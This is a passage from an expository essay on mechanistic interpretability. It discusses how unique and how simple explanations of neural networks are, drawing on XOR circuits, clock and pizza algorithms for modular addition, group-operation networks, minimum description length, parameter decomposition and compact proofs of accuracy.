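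The parasite generalises to new vocabulary because it combines a distinction that Llama really makes, between food and entertainment, with a direction that does control sentiment. Llama makes the distinction even for foods that the search never used. Only the connection between the distinction and the direction is spurious, and new vocabulary does not test it.

A simpler way to reject this program is to run it without any intervention. It implies that every sentence about breakfast is negative, and Llama does not behave like that. The program about gender and verbs fails for the same reason, but this test does not reject the carry program, which adds correctly.

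| Proposed program | Do swaps work on new inputs? | Does it match the network without swaps? |
|---|---|---|
| Order of names, untrained Pythia | Not with new names | No |
| Topic decides sentiment, Llama | Yes | No |
| Carry in addition, Llama | Yes | Yes |

The carry passes both tests but is still probably a parasite, because the model could add without those coordinates and maps for nonsensical carries worked as well. Researchers could routinely apply these two checks. The second requires only a few alternative programs that nobody could believe, so researchers can use it without knowing how the network actually works.

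### Cheap implementation and demanding explanations

The remaining reply is to concede that it is easy for a network to implement a program, and to require more of an explanation than a match between the two. Geiger, Harding and Icard make the main argument for this reply. They argue that a system implements a program only relative to a class of permitted translations, and that the choice of class should depend on what we want computational explanations to do. They connect that choice with prediction and generalisation.

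They illustrate this with a small circuit for the equality task. The circuit computes D₁ = (a = b), and separately computes the final answer, D₂, directly from all four objects. It outputs D₂, so D₁ has no effect. We can nevertheless translate the circuit into the program that compares two equalities, by setting B₁ to D₁ and making B₂ True when D₁ and D₂ agree. D₂ is True when the two equalities agree, so comparing it with the first equality always gives the second. The translation is invertible, so it loses no information.

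Setting B₁ to False in the program should change the output, but setting D₁ to False in the circuit does nothing. To get the right effect, we have to replace the rule for computing D₂ with one that uses only c and d. Under this translation, changing one variable in the program means rewiring part of the circuit. The program would therefore be a poor guide to which parts of the circuit do what, even if the circuit technically implements it.

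Geiger, Harding and Icard also warn that permissive translations lead to too many claims about what a system represents. They adopt three conditions for an internal state to represent a property: the state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. The gender coordinate in the verb example carries the right information, but it fails the second condition because the model does not use it to choose a verb. However, researchers usually test whether a model uses information by intervening, and a parasite feature passes that test. They need some evidence of use from the model's normal operation, such as the effect of removing the coordinate.

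The case for requiring generalisation is that an explanation should tell us something we did not put into it. A map that has only stored the program's answers cannot be used to predict the answer for an input it has not stored. Generalisation therefore distinguishes the theorem's construction from a usable explanation, without assuming that networks store everything linearly.

If generalisation is the only extra condition, though, it is both too strict and too weak. It is too strict because it rules out the accurate account of a network that has memorised random labels. That account is a list of what the network memorised, and it can't predict new cases because there is no rule to predict them from. It is too weak because, as the sentiment example shows, a spurious connection between two real features can carry over to new inputs as reliably as a genuine one.

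Predicting a network's ordinary outputs on new inputs cannot distinguish between programs that compute the same function. Researchers need interventions to do that, and what an intervention means depends on the map between the program and the network.

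## Whether a network has one correct explanation

Complicated alignment maps can match a network to almost any program that gives the right answers. Even with simple maps, several programs often match the same network. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions together determine its parameters uniquely. For example, if an experiment measures only the sum of two quantities and the sum is 7, the quantities are not identifiable, because 3 + 4 and 2 + 5 fit equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to mechanistic interpretability in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They call explanations identifiable if only one explanation of a fixed behaviour passes a fixed set of tests.

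Under one definition, two explanations of a network are incompatible if they have the same aim and simplify the network in the same way, but name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By this definition, an account of what a network computes does not conflict with an account of how it does so.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues chose a network so small that a computer could check its possible explanations one by one. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output, and it computes exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one input is true. XOR can be written as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". These formulas always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps.

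In the strategy that Méloux and colleagues call "where-then-what", researchers first look for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then interpret its units. The team tested every circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each unit as a logic gate. Suppose a unit's activation is the sum of the two inputs, which is 0, 1 or 2. If activations above 0.5 count as true, the unit is an OR gate, but if the threshold is 1.5, it is an AND gate. Either reading is acceptable as long as the later units have readings that fit it. The circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, and 45,543 in total.

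The opposite strategy, "what-then-where", starts with a program and searches the network for its variables, as distributed alignment search does. Méloux and colleagues searched only groups of neurons and ranges of activation, without the rotations that distributed alignment search uses. They tested only the two formulas above, out of 56 that a network of this depth might implement. Each formula had placements in the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, 159 in total.

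As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for where-then-what and from 8 to 3,700 for what-then-where. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced these numbers, but adding gates beyond about four did not reduce them further. The team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

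These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement. A circuit and the same circuit with one superfluous connection count as two, and a network with only four distinct inputs, apart from some added noise, provides little evidence for distinguishing explanations. But the two XOR formulas are different procedures by most standards, and both passed the field's main interventional test.

### Adding on a clock

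Modular addition is the task researchers have studied most thoroughly from this point of view. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

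According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. Let w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. The network turns the inputs a and b into the sines and cosines of wa and wb, and combines them:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It then gives each possible answer c the score

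cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

An ordinary clock, with 12 in place of 113 and k = 1, makes the arithmetic easier to follow. To add 10 and 3, we start with angles of 300 and 90 degrees. Their cosines are 0.5 and 0, and their sines are −0.87 and 1. The formulas give a cosine of 0.87 and a sine of 0.5 for the sum, which correspond to an angle of 30 degrees, or one o'clock. The answer 1 gets a score of 1, the answer 2 gets 0.87, and the answer 7, directly opposite 1 on the clock, gets −1.

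With 113 positions on one circle, the correct answer would score only about 0.0015 higher than its neighbours, so the network adds up scores from several circles. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a higher frequency gives a sharper peak at the right answer but also creates peaks elsewhere. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and its immediate neighbours about −2. Frequency 14 gives 0.998 to an answer that is off by 8, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn. Some of the other circles give that answer much lower scores, so its total is only about 1.4.

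Several kinds of evidence support this account. A weighted sum of the five predicted waves explains 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Of the 512 units in the ReLU layer, 433 closely follow a formula with a single frequency. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made performance drop sharply. Removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest of the signal was apparently noise.

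The account also helped explain grokking. Throughout training, Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and without them. The network memorised the training pairs during the first 1,400 passes. From then until about pass 9,400, it built the trigonometric circuit, but its performance on unseen pairs hardly changed. The sudden improvement came afterwards, when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers.

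As Furman noted, a table of all 12,769 sums cannot distinguish this network from one that memorised the answers. The table also doesn't predict what happens when someone removes frequency 14, or explain why accuracy jumped so late. The program "add the numbers and take the remainder" is far shorter than the table but has the same limitations. The trigonometric account is longer than this program because it also describes things that happen inside the network.

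### Adding inside the circle

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found what they took to be a different algorithm in networks that add modulo 59. The clock algorithm, as they call the one above, has to multiply sines and cosines of the two inputs, and a transformer can use attention to do this. Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with attention fixed at a constant value. These networks simply average the two points on the circle, which gives a point inside it:

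cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

On the ordinary clock, the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies in the direction of 15 degrees. The midpoint of 5 and 8, which also add up to 1, lies in the opposite direction, at 195 degrees. All pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, and doubling either angle gives the 30 degrees that stand for 1. Each possible answer therefore owns a pair of opposite slices, hence the name "pizza". ReLU units can double the angle approximately, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The final score for an answer c is

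|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the distance between the inputs. For 10 and 3 the factor is 0.26, so the signal is about a quarter as strong as the clock's. For 1 and 7, which are opposite each other, the factor is zero. Their midpoint is the centre of the circle, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the network cannot distinguish these two sums. With 59 positions, no two numbers are exactly opposite, and using several circles compensates for most of the weakness in the signal.

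Zhong and colleagues used the extra factor to distinguish the algorithms. When they isolated single circles in a network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores and the clock formula about 75%. As they increased the role of attention, networks switched from pizza to clock at a fairly sharp boundary, and some seemed to combine the two. Much of the evidence that Nanda and colleagues gave for the clock, such as the wave patterns and the effects of removing frequencies, would also fit a pizza network.

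Neither algorithm covers every network. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged their numbers in clean circles, and 6–12% of the deeper ones did. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which the team left for later study. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues ran the ReLU layer on every possible input to confirm that it doubles the angle, but didn't show how it does so. Their explanation of that step therefore still relied on a table.

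### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clocks and pizzas are versions of the same algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those that leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. From 0 to 90, the only number on both lists is 10.

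In a network, each frequency supplies a clue of this kind. With a modulus of 113, frequency 14 gives the highest score to the right answer, a slightly lower score to the answers 8 away from it, a lower score again to those 16 away, and so on. Another frequency gives high scores to a different set of answers, and only the right answer scores highly at every frequency. The clues are approximate because 113 is prime and can't be split into smaller factors. McCracken and colleagues call this the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

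They tested this on transformers and on networks without attention, with one to four layers. In the networks without attention, they could replace the input to every unit with a sum of simple waves and still get perfect accuracy. Deeper layers of transformers also needed a second kind of wave. The theory implies that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only as fast as the logarithm of the modulus, and their measurements of clocks, pizzas and other networks agreed closely. When they trained networks to add modulo 66, which has divisors other than 1 and itself, the networks tended to use frequencies that gave exact clues.

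The unified account adds to the local ones by predicting how many frequencies a network will need for a different modulus, which the clock formulas for one network do not. It also separates features that recur across networks from those that vary by chance, such as which frequencies a network uses. The account is stringent in Kitcher's sense because it excludes a network that memorises its answers and because it could have failed the tests that McCracken and colleagues ran.

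The unifying abstract algorithm does not specify how a network combines its two inputs, so someone who wants to know which sums a pizza network is likely to get wrong still needs the pizza formula.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, a follow-up by much of the same team, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examine the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. For a single frequency, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation in the values entering the ReLU layer. In both networks these values formed a filled disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts, rather than the circle predicted by the clock algorithm. Comparisons across hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

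This is strong evidence that the two kinds of network have the same geometry at that layer. However, Zhong and colleagues had also found that the outputs differed, with the score of the correct answer depending much less on the distance between the inputs in their clock network. Networks can share an early step and differ later, so whether these two use the same algorithm still depends partly on which differences matter. Yanofsky's definition of an algorithm does not settle that either.

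Earlier studies had found that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime used waves of every frequency, which suggested a different and more complicated algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the apparent complexity to the choice of waves, which suited addition but not multiplication. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 2 = 3², 6 = 3³ and 5 = 3⁵. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add the exponents, 2 + 3 = 5, which gives 3⁵, or 5. (The ordinary product, 12, also leaves a remainder of 5.) Described in terms of exponents of this kind, a transformer that multiplies modulo 113 uses only a few frequencies, and its algorithm reduces to addition.

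### Networks that combine permutations

A similar dispute arose over a harder family of tasks, which involve mathematical groups. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, as in modular addition. Another example is the 120 permutations, or reorderings, of five objects, where the result depends on the order in which they are applied.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed a single algorithm that works for all finite groups. The network represents the two operations to be combined as matrices (square tables of numbers), multiplies them and compares the product with each possible answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the algorithm becomes the clock. In a network trained on permutations of five objects, two families of matrices explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores. The families a network used varied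 with its random starting point. Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence for weak universality (networks share general principles) and against strong universality (they share the same circuits).

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same set-up and reached a different conclusion. They found that, for almost every unit, a permutation's contribution took only a few distinct values, depending on which of several classes, called cosets, the permutation belonged to. One coset, for example, contains every permutation that sends the first object to the fifth place. Groups of units effectively compute whether object i is in place j for each of the 25 object-place pairs, and the results together identify the permutation. They presented this as a different algorithm from matrix multiplication and supported it with interventions.

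Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed. The matrices shuffle a small, fixed set of vectors that the network has learned. For permutations of five objects, these can be five evenly spaced vectors. The matrices are present, as Chughtai and colleagues said. But because they only shuffle a fixed set, each permutation can contribute only a few values to a unit, which is the pattern Stander and colleagues saw.

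Wu and colleagues showed that the two explanations were compatible, then used their own account to prove minimum levels of accuracy for trained networks. They could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, whereas the earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. The new account is therefore more useful as well as tidier, although it may be incomplete for the other 55%.

McCracken and colleagues conjecture that exact or approximate cosets will appear in networks trained on any group. They tested only modular addition themselves and relied on the work of Stander and colleagues for permutations. Most groups are of neither kind, so the conjecture remains largely untested.

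### Comparing explanations without stating them

All these disputes began with a proposed algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) instead try to determine whether two networks share an interpretation before anyone has stated what it is. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

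Nobody can list all those networks, so Sun and Toneva use samples. They make variants of each network by altering components that do not affect the behaviour in question. They then measure how well a linear map can convert one network's activations into another's, in both directions. If networks 1 and 2 work in the same way, a variant of network 1 should resemble network 2 more closely than network 1 about half the time. Their congruity score is 1 when this holds exactly and 0 when variants always resemble their own original more closely.

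Sun and Toneva first tested the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs to check whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs used sorting and two used counting, and they built 100 networks from each program. Networks built from the same program had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between networks built from different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks, so the score also reflected how closely the programs were related.

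They next compared language models on indirect object identification, the name-completion task. Earlier research had found that GPT-2 models used one circuit and Pythia models another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them. If this similarity within families holds more widely, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one in the same family.

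The method still needs some prior knowledge. To make variants of the language models, Sun and Toneva had to know which components mattered for the task, which they learned from circuits other researchers had found. A high score also does not show what the shared interpretation is.

Whether two networks count as using the same algorithm also depends on the similarity measure. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that networks that receive the two numbers side by side, rather than averaged, form a torus (the surface of a ring) instead of a disc. They group the two shapes together because a linear map can flatten the torus into the disc, but no linear map can reverse this because the disc contains less information. Sun and Toneva's measure requires conversion in both directions, so it might well separate networks that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues consider variants of one algorithm.

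### How much non-uniqueness matters

If a test accepts two explanations that contradict each other, passing it is weak evidence for either. The XOR results show that passing such a test cannot establish that an explanation is the network's one algorithm. The explanations may still be useful, because both formulas correctly predicted the effect of every swap in the test. Few people would say that classical mechanics explains nothing, even though, as Méloux and colleagues point out, its Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities and make identical predictions.

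A more relaxed response is that explanations may differ because they describe different levels or serve different purposes. This suits clocks and pizzas quite well. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two versions of a search procedure, one written with a queue and the other with a linked list. A programmer could call these the same algorithm or not, depending on the job. But the response does not suit the XOR network, because Méloux and colleagues kept the level and purpose fixed. It would also have been a bad response to the dispute over permutations, because if both teams had agreed that each account was valid in its own way, nobody would have had a reason to look for the structure they had missed.

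One could instead require only that an explanation let researchers predict and control the network, and accept every explanation that does so. This is reasonable if researchers state in advance which predictions they need. Two accounts that have made the same predictions on every test so far can still make different predictions about a new input or the effect of removing a component, and someone who relies on one account may not know the other exists.

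The remaining option is to make the tests stricter. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for all of a network's internal states and give causal evidence that anything it leaves out does not matter. They also recommend combining several kinds of test. The work on permutations supports this approach, since requiring a proof distinguished between accounts that had each seemed well supported. Stricter tests seem the best of these responses, but several explanations may still pass them, or they may reject every explanation a person could understand.

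In the experiments by Méloux and colleagues, neither simplicity nor sparsity narrowed the surviving explanations to one. They also question whether one extra unit is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. Counting units ignores the thresholds that turn activations into "true" and "false", so an explanation with fewer units could need a longer description once those are included.

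## Measuring simplicity

The description length of an explanation of a network is the number of bits needed to state it in a chosen language, including any units, thresholds, formulas and lists of exceptions it contains. Description length quantifies Kitcher's preference for a few patterns that cover many facts, though the number depends on the language.

### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that prints the data and then stops. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, compares three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001, so a one-line loop can print it. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence can print it. The third is also random but has about four 0s for every 1, so a program of roughly 7,200 bits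 can print it.

A network's behaviour over a finite set of inputs is also a piece of data, since we can write out its outputs in a fixed order. The behaviour therefore has a well-defined Kolmogorov complexity, but we may never learn what it is, because provably no program can find the shortest description of every piece of data. Any description we find gives only an upper limit on the complexity.

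### A rule and its exceptions

The minimum description length principle is a practical relative of Kolmogorov complexity. Its simplest version, the two-part code, chooses the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H)

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the number needed to state the data D with its help. If H gives the data a probability P, then L(D | H) is −log₂ P.

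Suppose a network adds numbers modulo 113 but gets 20 of the 12,769 possible pairs wrong. Each number takes 7 bits, so a full table of outputs takes 12,769 × 7 = 89,383 bits. The rule `(a+b)%113` has nine characters, or 72 bits at 8 bits each. Listing the exceptions takes 14 bits for their count and 21 bits for each one (two inputs and the wrong answer).

| Description | Hypothesis | Data given the hypothesis | Total bits |
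|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | 0 | 89,383 | 89,383 |
| Rule with no exceptions allowed | 72 | Infinite | Infinite |
| Rule plus 20 exceptions | 72 | 434 | 506 |

The bare rule fails because it assigns zero probability to the network's actual behaviour, and −log₂ 0 is infinite. The rule with exceptions stays shorter than the table until the network makes about 4,250 errors, a third of all pairs.

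If the errors follow a pattern, a better hypothesis can account for them. Suppose the network wrongly answers 0 whenever a is 5 and b is below 20. The rule `0 if a==5 and b<20 else (a+b)%113` covers all 20 errors, and the total falls to 278 bits, including 14 bits to state that there are no exceptions. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Vitányi and Li, 2008) gives a related condition for an idealised version of the principle. Roughly, the data should be random relative to each hypothesis under consideration, so that the corrections contain no further pattern.

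The total does not determine where the hypothesis ends and the corrections begin. We could move all 20 exceptions into the rule and still have 506 bits. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) makes the general point that a hypothesis allowing only the observed data always reaches the smallest total, so we should aim for a simple hypothesis with a nearly minimal total. This helps with a puzzle that Geiger, Harding and Icard raised about a network that fits a simple program except on one pair of objects. A program with the exception built in may give the same total, but the simple program is the shorter hypothesis, and it lets us still call the exception a mistake.

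Short descriptions also have an advantage in prediction because there are few of them. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) notes that in a language where no description is the beginning of another, at most 2ᵏ descriptions have k bits or fewer. A short rule that fits many observations is therefore unlikely to fit them by luck. In *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, Chatterjee and Sudijono (2024) use this kind of count to study networks that label numbers up to N as prime or not prime. They prove that, of all the networks that fit a large enough random sample, the one with the shortest description will, with high probability, label nearly all the other numbers correctly.

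The theorem has limited use for small N. The required sample grows with the cube of the number of lines in a prime-testing program multiplied by the square of its number of variables. For a program with ten lines and eight variables, this is a factor of 64,000. Ordinary training also does not search for the shortest network.

### Fixing the accuracy and minimising the length

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-part code to explanations of networks. The code's total length is the length of the explanation plus the length of the corrections needed to recover the network's behaviour.

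With noisy data, we do not know in advance how closely a hypothesis should fit. A network's behaviour has no such noise, because researchers can compute it exactly. Gauderis and colleagues therefore set a required level of faithfulness and look for the simplest explanation that reaches it. For the network that adds, the 72-bit rule is sufficient if 99.8% agreement is acceptable. Someone who needs to know every failure has to require 100% agreement and accept a more complex explanation that covers the exceptions.

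They also require an explanation of the network's structure to be consistent with an explanation of its behaviour. If one researcher calls a unit a line detector because it sits between the edge filters and the curve detectors in the circuit, and another ignores the wiring and names the unit after what it computes, the two names have to agree. A label based only on structure may be wrong about what the unit does. An explanation based only on behaviour could not distinguish Networks A and B, the earlier examples that find the larger of two numbers by different steps.

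An empty explanation can easily satisfy this requirement. If we call every component "a mathematical function", the label is correct whether we look at the component's place in the wiring or at what it computes, but this explanation would be just as valid for any other network. Gauderis and colleagues therefore add that a reader must be able to use each component's explanation to rebuild what the component computes, to within a chosen tolerance. This rules out "a mathematical function" but allows "adds its inputs and takes the remainder after dividing by 113".

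The network's complete arithmetic also passes, so its only disadvantage is its length. Gauderis and colleagues divide the length into two parts. The first part describes the components and their wiring, and its length is the same for every reader once the code is fixed. The second connects the components to concepts the reader already has. They calculate the length of the first part for a small network that turns 64 input numbers into four scores, two for animals and two for colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each component or connection.

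| Structure | Components and connections | Weights | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large table of weights | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Animal and colour parts that share an intermediate step | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| The same, with the colour part disconnected from that step | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The shortest version is also the easiest to understand, because we can study the colour part without the animal part.

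### Splitting a network's weights into parts

A method called parameter decomposition uses the same principle. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, write a network's weights as a sum of components, each a full set of weights. They train the components so that together they add up to the original weights, the network needs as few of them as possible for any one input, and each one is simple.

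Simple here means having a low rank. A table of weights has rank one if it takes a single weighted sum of its inputs and writes the result along a single direction. A table of rank r combines r such operations. For each component in use on an input, the idealised cost is

log₂ C + αr

bits, where C is the number of components, r is the component's total rank and α is the number of bits of precision. The first term is the cost of naming the component.

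With C = 1,024 and α = 8, a rank-one component takes 18 bits to describe, so an input that needs two takes 36. Merged into one rank-two component, the two take 26 bits, even for an input that needs only one of them. Merging therefore saves bits if both are active on more than 8/18, or 44%, of the inputs that use either. If α is zero, everything merges back into the original network, and if α is very large, nothing merges. The researcher's choice of α therefore affects how many parts the network seems to have.

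Braun and colleagues tested an approximate version of this measure on small networks whose parts they believed they knew. One network compresses five inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them. The method found a component for each input, pointing in almost exactly the right direction but about 10% too small. Another network computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, and the method found a component for each function, even when the neurons were spread over two layers. But the results depended heavily on the settings, including how many components the researchers allowed to be active.

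*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) removes the need to choose that number. It uses only rank-one pieces and trains small auxiliary networks to estimate how much each piece matters for a given input. Training shrinks the unimportant pieces by random amounts, requires the output to stay the same, and penalises high estimates of importance. On the network with five inputs, the pieces came out at nearly the right size.

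The new method also gave a different result for the network with 100 functions. The earlier method had split the weights leading out of the neurons into 100 components, roughly one per function, while the new one found a single component of rank 50. The team attributes the earlier result to a badly chosen setting. Both methods were designed to meet the same three conditions, so aiming for those conditions did not prevent a mistake even on a toy network.

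In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a language model with 67 million parameters. They shrank unimportant pieces at random, but also searched for the most damaging combination of shrinkages and trained the pieces to withstand it. This produced about 10,000 active pieces, of which the model needed an average of 205 at each position in a text. Many had readable roles; for example, one pair detects "it" together with a verb such as "is". The team changed how the model predicts emoticons by editing a single piece by hand.

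The decomposition is far from exact. When the unimportant pieces were shrunk at random, the model predicted text only as well as the original had after about 27% of its training. The model's output held up fairly well after 20 steps of the search for damaging combinations, but was ruined by 160 steps.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that the weights alone allow too many decompositions. Their method ties each piece to a feature in the network's activations. They tested it on one table of weights from each of three language models, the largest with eight billion parameters. In one test, a language model saw five texts, four that activate one piece and one that activates a different piece, and had to pick the odd one out. For pieces of Gemma-2-2B, it was right 62% of the time with their method and 20% of the time, no better than guessing, with the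 2026 method of Bushnaq's team.

### Few parts at a time, many parts in total

A network may need only a few parts for each input and still have no short explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme case in which we invent a component for every training input that produces the right output, then add one last component so that they all sum to the original weights. Each input needs only one component, but the components form a giant lookup table, and we could have made them without looking inside the network.

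They exclude this case by requiring that unimportant components can be removed in any combination. In the lookup table, the components for other inputs cancel out only when all of them are present with the last one, so removing some of them changes the answer. The requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of components explains the first input and another explains the second, the two sets together should give the right output for both.

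It isn't clear how strictly to apply this requirement. If it is too weak, the explanations may not combine, but if it is too strong, a search can exploit tiny amounts of noise in unused parts and reject decompositions that seem good. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring robustness to the removals and edits that researchers will actually make. Cao and colleagues left the requirement out of their method because it had mixed or negative effects in their tests. Their pieces are easier to read, but there is less assurance that explanations of single inputs will combine.

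An explanation can be long even when its pieces combine correctly. In the 67-million-parameter model, naming the 205 pieces needed at one position takes about 2,700 bits. But each piece consists of between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers, so all the pieces that are ever active contain between 15 and 38 million numbers in total. The team decomposed about 28 million weights, so the full list of pieces is roughly as long as the weights it describes. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that minimising the description of the weights in use is only a stand-in for finding a short description of the computation, and that they have no general measure of how simple a piece's computation is.

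### How the language changes the answer

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. By the invariance theorem, the lengths of the shortest programs for the same data in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data. This is because a program in one language can begin with an interpreter for the other, so the constant is at most about the length of that interpreter.

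For very long data the constant hardly matters, but for small cases it can be larger than all the description lengths we want to compare. An interpreter might take many thousands of bits, whereas the full list of exceptions for the network that adds took 434. We could also invent a language in which one character stands for that network's exact behaviour, including its mistakes.

The animal-and-colour network shows the same problem without such an artificial language. Changing the constants can reverse the direction of the comparison, which Gauderis and colleagues say matters more than the constants themselves. If each component or connection takes 75 bits instead of 16, the single table needs 2,273 bits and the version with separate parts needs 2,275. The version with separate parts still needs fewer bits than the version with a shared step, whatever the constants, because it has fewer connections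 and fewer weights, so a researcher can trust that comparison much more.

The usual reply, as Grünwald describes it, is to replace general-purpose languages with a restricted one suited to the problem, such as polynomials for points on a curve. We can then calculate the shortest description, but we will miss any regularity the language cannot express. Proponents can also point out that no language gives everything a short description, since at most 2ᵏ descriptions can have k bits or fewer. Choosing a language therefore commits researchers to a guess about which explanations are likely, provided they choose it before they look at the network. These replies make the measure usable, but it still depends on who chooses the language.

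### Short programs that are no help to a reader

The shortest program may be far too slow to use. For example, a Go program that searches every possible continuation would play perfectly and fit on a few pages, but no computer could finish calculating its first move.

The short training recipe that Lillicrap and Kording recommended studying can be just as unhelpful. A short script could train a network to add modulo 113, using the addition rule to generate the training pairs and a standard random-number generator with a known seed to set the starting weights. Rerunning the script on the same hardware would reproduce every weight exactly, but a reader would learn nothing from it about how the network adds.

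The requirement that a reader can rebuild each component does not clearly exclude this script, because a reader can rebuild them all by running it. Gauderis and colleagues concede that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing power and so model people poorly. They point to epiplexity, a recent proposal that aims to measure the structure an observer with limited computing power can extract.

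What counts as simple also depends on what the reader already knows. The network that multiplies modulo 113 looked complicated until researchers described it in terms of exponents, and that description is short only for someone who understands exponents. Gauderis and colleagues propose choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to structures people find easier, such as those with few connections or a clear hierarchy. They prove that if the code ranks structures by how difficult people find them, every compression that preserves the network's function gives an explanation that is at least as concise overall.

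The proof is sound, but it assumes the hardest part, which is that the code ranks networks by simplicity in the same order that people would. Nobody has shown this for any particular code, and testing it would require experiments with readers. Gauderis and colleagues say that their results do not depend on networks being understandable, because if a network has no simpler interpretation, the search for a compression under such a code will fail. But the search can also fail when a short description exists, since no program can find the shortest description in every case.

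## Explanations written for a machine to check

If the simplicity of an explanation depends on its reader, we can write explanations for a computer instead of a person. A computer can work through an argument with millions of steps, even if none of the steps means anything to a person. We can then judge the explanation by what the computer can derive from it, such as a guarantee or a prediction about the network.

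### Compact proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) turns explanations of a network into proofs that it reaches a certain accuracy. At one extreme, the proof consists of running the network on every possible input and counting the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but it is too long to be practical for all but tiny tasks and uses no knowledge of how the network works. At the other extreme, a one-line proof shows that the network is right at least 0% of the time. To find a proof between these extremes, we need a reason to treat many inputs together.

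Researchers trained 151 small transformers to name the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences. The researchers used ordinary interpretability methods to find out how the networks do this. Each network has a single attention head, which takes a weighted average over the four positions. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so a 57 gets nearly 500 times the weight of a 52. The head then copies what it attends to into the output.

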